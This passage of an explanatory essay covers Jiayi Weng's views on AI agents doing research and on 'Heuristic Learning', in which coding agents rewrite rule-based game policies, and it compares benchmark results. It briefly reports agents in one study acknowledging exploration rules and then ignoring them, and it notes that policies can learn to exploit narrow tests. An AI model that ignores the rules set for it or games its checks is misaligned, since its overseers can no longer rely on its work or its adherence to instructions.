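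OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone. Finishing a task is also much easier than replacing a person. If an agent had a 46% chance of completing each of a project's five independent tasks, it would complete all five without help only about 2% of the time. In the earlier post that Fortune covered, OpenAI said people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, which are parts of a researcher's job that Weng's argument does not cover.

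In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those parts more directly. The two case studies that ended in rejection used the central questions of unpublished conference papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper on each. The original authors graded Claude's papers out of 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

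The agents fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also good. Both reviewers thought these ideas resembled their own early approaches, which supports Weng's claim that ideas are easy to come by. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

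The agents could do the engineering but not the research, which appears to reverse Weng's order. However, they were running ordinary experiments with existing tools, which is much easier than rebuilding a large company's training system. The result does undercut his reason for putting researchers first, because the agents had ideas and ran experiments easily but failed at judging the evidence and changing direction. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in its test, though TasteVal suggests that models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments.

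Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

Neither study covers sales. McGrew, whose prediction is similar to Weng's, expects agents to write contracts while clients still go to human lawyers for deeper advice.

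### An agent as chief executive

The host suggested that an agent with unlimited context could keep a large company's information consistent. Weng agreed and added that every company might one day have such an agent as its chief executive, because no person can keep all of a large organization's information in their head.

Agents can still make poor use of information they have access to. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could check their remaining time and money whenever they liked, but they managed both badly. The agents also acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them. The researchers partly blamed this on how the software shortened old context to make room for new material. Unlimited context might fix the forgetting, but it would not by itself improve an agent's judgement.

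Weng's idea also conflicts with what he said earlier in the interview about Sam Altman's brief removal in 2023. He said Altman might be the hardest person for AI to replace, because he has to raise money, obtain computing power and deal with governments. Weng gave the same reason for putting sales last. An agent might therefore take over a chief executive's work of coordinating the company long before anyone trusts it to negotiate with investors.

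### Closed models and cheap products

Weng divides OpenAI's mission into achieving AGI and making it benefit everyone. He thinks the best way to achieve the second part is to offer products as cheaply as possible. He said anyone can use the free version of ChatGPT, while most people would not know what to do with a file of model weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

Weng argues for keeping the best models closed because training them costs a lot of money and some people will always put profit first. If OpenAI released its best model, a competitor could improve it slightly, keep the new version closed and take the customers. OpenAI would then struggle to raise money for the next model. Weng said he would happily release his RL infrastructure if OpenAI had unlimited resources. John Schulman once asked him about releasing it, but he decided it would be bad for the company.

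The host said this makes sense if AGI is very close, but objected that if AGI is still far off, openness might help OpenAI get there sooner, because outside researchers could find problems and suggest improvements. Weng accepted that this could work but thought the risk of losing the lead was too great.

The RL scaling study is a good example of what the host meant. ScaleRL combined a loss function and precision fix published by the Chinese company MiniMax with methods from other groups. Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. McGrew recalled reading academic papers that rediscovered things OpenAI had found long before.

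Competition, rather than closed models, makes products cheap. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that agents will sell for little more than the cost of running them, because companies with similar models will undercut each other. Open models add to that competition, which lowers prices for users but makes it harder for a lab to pay for its next model.

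## Learning by editing code instead of training a network

In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026), Weng proposes a way for AI systems to improve without training a neural network. A coding agent keeps rewriting an ordinary program until the program plays a game well. He calls this Heuristic Learning, because the programs consist of heuristics, or hand-written rules such as "move left when the ball is on the left". He thinks it could be the next paradigm in AI after large-scale RL.

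Weng got the idea while looking for a way to check EnvPool's games. Running a neural network every time took too much compute, and a random player rarely gets far enough into a game to reveal problems. So he had Codex, using gpt-5.4, write rule-based players. Some of them scored about as well as networks trained with RL.

### How Heuristic Learning works

At first Weng simply asked Codex for a strategy that solved Breakout, and the result was mediocre. The low score didn't tell him whether the agent had misunderstood the controls, the screen or the game. He then asked it to maintain a whole loop:

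1. Try out the actions and see what the game returns.
2. Write code that finds the important objects, such as the ball.
3. Write a policy and play full games with it.
4. Record the scores and make videos.
5. Work out why the policy failed and edit the code.
6. Simplify the code, check that it still does everything it could do before, and start again.

A Heuristic System is everything the agent maintains this way, including the policy, the code that reads the game's state, tests, records of past trials and the agent's notes. The language model behind the agent does not change.

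| | Deep RL | Heuristic Learning |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the actions | A neural network | Code, such as rules or a short-range planner |
| What an update changes | The network's weights | The code, tests, settings and notes |
| Feedback | Mainly a fixed reward | Rewards, failed tests, logs, videos and human comments |
| Memory of past attempts | None, or a replay buffer of old steps | Written records of trials, reasons for failure and old versions of the code |

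A single edit can produce a much better policy, while a network improves through many small updates. People can also read the program and see why it acts as it does.

Rule-based programs have a bad reputation because people used to maintain them by hand. Someone would add a rule to fix one case and break another, and eventually nobody dared delete anything. Weng argues that many of these programs were capable enough but too hard to maintain, and that coding agents have now made maintenance easy.

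### Forgetting and coupling complexity

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a neural network learns something new. The network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that helps with one task can damage another. In a Heuristic System, an old ability can be stored as a rule, with a test that fails if a later edit breaks it.

This makes forgetting easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. In the note *Jiayi Weng*, a commentator on the essay objects that a new branch in a program can break an old one. Weng acknowledges this in the essay and lists other ways to fail, such as a test so narrow that the policy learns to exploit it. Rules can also accumulate until even the agent can't maintain them, so he thinks the agent must regularly rewrite its patches as simpler rules.

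Weng uses the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent rules, states, tests and past constraints that an agent has to consider in one update. It doesn't depend directly on length, so a well-organized 500-line program may be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other. Ten rules that can all affect each other make 45 pairs to check, but splitting them into two independent groups of five leaves 20.

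Good tests let an agent maintain a more complex system because it can run them instead of working out every consequence of an edit in advance. Weng says how complex a system an agent can maintain also depends on the model's strength, context, memory, tools and iteration speed. He doesn't explain why iteration speed matters, but an agent that gets results quickly can make one small change at a time and see its effect. This extends his argument about research teams to a single agent. It also fits his doubt that AI could handle infrastructure code, where tests are slow and expensive. He calls these ideas working hypotheses, and the essay doesn't measure coupling complexity.

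### Breakout

Codex first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen. It then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for values that matched their positions. The policy read those values, predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. Its first version scored 99.

| Score | Problem | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 99 → 387 | Not recorded | Set a "tunnel offset", apparently an aiming adjustment, to zero |
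| 387 → 507 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a reward, shift the paddle's target by up to 12 pixels to change the ball's path |
| 507 → 839 | The paddle moved too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of those balls |
| 839 → 864 | The 12-pixel shift pulled the paddle away from the ball when few bricks were left | After the first wall of bricks, reduce the shift as the ball approaches, and correct for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement |

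The maximum score is 864, and the final policy reached it in all three test games. When the policy scored 387, it already returned the ball well. Codex looked at a video and the last few dozen steps and found that the ball was stuck in a loop, whereas a person might have kept trying to make the returns more accurate. As the last row shows, the fix for that loop caused a new problem later in the game, which is why coupling matters.

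Codex then replaced the memory readings with positions taken from the screen image. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against saying that the agent learned Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because it already had a working strategy from the memory version, which had used 43,303 steps by the time it scored 387.

### MuJoCo and Atari57

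In MuJoCo's Ant task, Codex started with a rhythmic gait that averaged 2,291 points and finished with a policy that averaged about 6,000. Most of the gain came from a planner that tests dozens of small corrections in a local copy of the simulator before each step. A similar policy averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task. Weng says both results are in the usual range for deep RL, but a standard PPO policy can't test actions in a simulator before it acts.

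To see whether the method worked beyond a few chosen examples, Weng ran it on Atari57, a standard set of 57 games. For each game, Codex made three attempts using screen images and three using the game's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The agents had no human help and could not train a network or read the games' source code, and every game step they used counted.

Scores on different games are not comparable, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalized score:

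(score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A result of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the human. The table gives the median across the 57 games. The Codex figures in the last column were taken at 9.7 million steps.

| | 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, game memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | Lower than Codex | 0.88 |
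| PPO, CleanRL with EnvPool | Lower than Codex | 0.92 |

Codex improved faster at first, but both versions of PPO were ahead by the end. The median doesn't show how much the results varied between games. Codex did relatively well on Skiing and Tennis, while PPO was far ahead on Video Pinball and Road Runner.

Weng also gives two figures that are more favourable to Codex. If he takes the better input mode for each game, Codex's final median is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's PPO and 0.98 for CleanRL's. If he takes the best single run for each game, the median is 1.18, but that run is the best of six attempts, which together used several times as many game steps. If one attempt had a 30% chance of beating the human score, the best of six would have an 88% chance. A fair comparison would also use the best of six PPO runs.

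Counting game steps also leaves out the computation Codex used to read logs, write code and watch videos, as Weng acknowledges. And gpt-5.4 was probably trained on text about these decades-old games, perhaps including code for playing them, while PPO starts with random weights and has to learn what a ball is and what each action does. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent with this background knowledge needs little practice, but they don't show that editing code is a more efficient way to learn something new.

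### Earlier policies written as programs

Researchers were writing policies as programs well before Weng's essay. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) cites VIPER (2018) and LEAPS (2021) as examples from before large language models. In the 2025 paper, a language model repeatedly revised Python policies for three Atari games.

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO |
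|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) |

DQN is an older deep RL algorithm. The program's time advantage also depends heavily on the RL software it is compared with. Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimized system running 32 games in parallel can score about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes.

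They gave their model more help than Weng gave Codex. They wrote the outline of each policy and some starter code, and a separate tool supplied the position and speed of every object. Codex had to find the objects, choose its own experiments, and keep tests and records. Weng's main additions are this wider loop and the claim that it could help with continual learning.

Kuang and colleagues also found an early sign of how much feedback matters. In Pong, a model that received only rewards from short stretches of play got stuck at 7 points. When it also received comments based on a full game, it reached the maximum of 21.

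### Limits and the proposed combination

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, requires a long series of correct moves before the first reward. One run scored 400 points with a fixed route of 86 "macro-actions", each a short sequence of moves. The program essentially replayed the route without reacting to the game, so it had not learned to play in general. Weng thinks games like this need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

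Perception is another limit. Weng can't imagine an agent writing pure Python that solves ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, without a neural network.

He therefore proposes combining code, networks and agents. In a robot, small networks would recognize objects and estimate their positions. A Heuristic System would handle new experience, safety limits and recovery from errors, with separate layers for joints, limbs, balance and the overall task. A language-model agent would improve the code and periodically train on the data it produced. For example, if the robot slipped on a wet floor, the agent could add a rule the same day and train later.

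Weng hasn't tested this design. He also says that training the language model on such specialized data without destabilizing it is an open problem.

Weng thinks Heuristic Learning could be the next step after pre-training, RLHF and large-scale RL, including RLVR. He writes that RLVR began to make tasks solvable if someone could verify the answer, and that with Heuristic Learning, "anything that can be continuously iterated on starts to become solvable."

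### Later tests

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested the approach on 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing drag on a cylinder. It uses the term "heuristic learning" but doesn't cite Weng. With the same number of simulation steps as the RL methods, Codex running GPT-5.5 beat the best of three RL algorithms on eight tasks, matched it on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, its program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best RL policy.

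This comparison is stricter than Weng's in some ways. The agents could not copy the simulator to look ahead, a restriction that would have ruled out his Ant planner. Garnier and colleagues also reported the agent's cost, which averaged $11.90 per task for Codex. The programs were short enough to interpret. For example, one that controls waves in a falling film of liquid waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time a wave takes to travel from the sensor to the jet.

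Yang, Liu and colleagues tested Weng's proposal directly in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026). They used 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua, Weng's old university, and ranked the agents' programs against 1,920 archived human entries. An agent could play up to 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and enter the full ranking up to 16 times.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six of the twelve games, and no model came first in the other six. Five of its wins were among the six games with the shortest rules, and only one was among the six with the longest. This fits Weng's idea that complexity limits what an agent can maintain, although rule length is not the same as coupling complexity.

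The results also supported his emphasis on feedback. A weaker model, GLM-5.3, did better in all three games tested when it saw detailed replays of its matches instead of only whether it had won. In a game called Dorado, it rose from 41st to 2nd place by editing its program. Some edits dropped it to 46th or 43rd, and it recovered by restoring the best version of its program.

More attempts helped less than a better model on four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly. When Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's budget, it made no progress on two of the games and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th on the others. Opus 5.5 outscored it on all four with the original budget, though Opus also ran in different agent software.

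In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, read each environment's source code before writing a policy. Codex beat standard RL algorithms on 15 of the 16 tasks where it could test its programs. In one maze, it reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, an RL method that learns to predict its environment, needed 400,000. Some of the RL baselines were weak, as DQN never reached the target on three of the four maze-like tasks.

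Access to the source code made less difference than the paper's title might suggest. It raised the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on five. The agent may already have known enough about these popular benchmarks to do without the code.

It did worse when it had to work only from recorded data and could not test its programs. On MuJoCo walking and running tasks it averaged 60, compared with 81 for the best RL method. This shows how much the method depends on feedback. It is consistent with Weng's Ant and HalfCheetah results, because his agent could run the simulator any number of times.

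### Whether this is bad news for RL

Jerry Tworek (@MillionInt on X) shared Weng's essay and called it "mostly a bearish take on RL". According to *social-stream · 2026-05-10* (2026), a log of that day's posts, he later added that if Codex can solve a game with a simple heuristic, RL will find the same heuristic, overfit to it and fail to generalize. On this view, the problem is the choice of games, because a high score from either method may only show that the game has a simple solution.

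Most of the evidence in Weng's essay comes from Atari and MuJoCo, although he had lost interest in them as benchmarks in 2022. The Tsinghua games are a better test because many have more complicated rules, and the results there were mixed.

Programs can overfit too. Zhang and colleagues took a policy written for a StarCraft battle of 8 soldiers against 9 and had the agent revise it for battles of other sizes, without any testing. The revised policy won 94% of battles with 10 against 11, but only 14% with 5 against 6 and none with 27 against 30. Weng accepts that heuristics can overfit and recommends simplifying the code and testing it on many random seeds.

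Heuristic Learning also depends on RL because, according to Weng, the coding agents that do the editing are trained with RLVR. If it works, engineers may train fewer small networks for individual games or machines, but they will have more reason to use RL to train better coding agents. Zhang and colleagues also see a use for RL, suggesting that an agent could write the first version of a policy and RL could then improve it.
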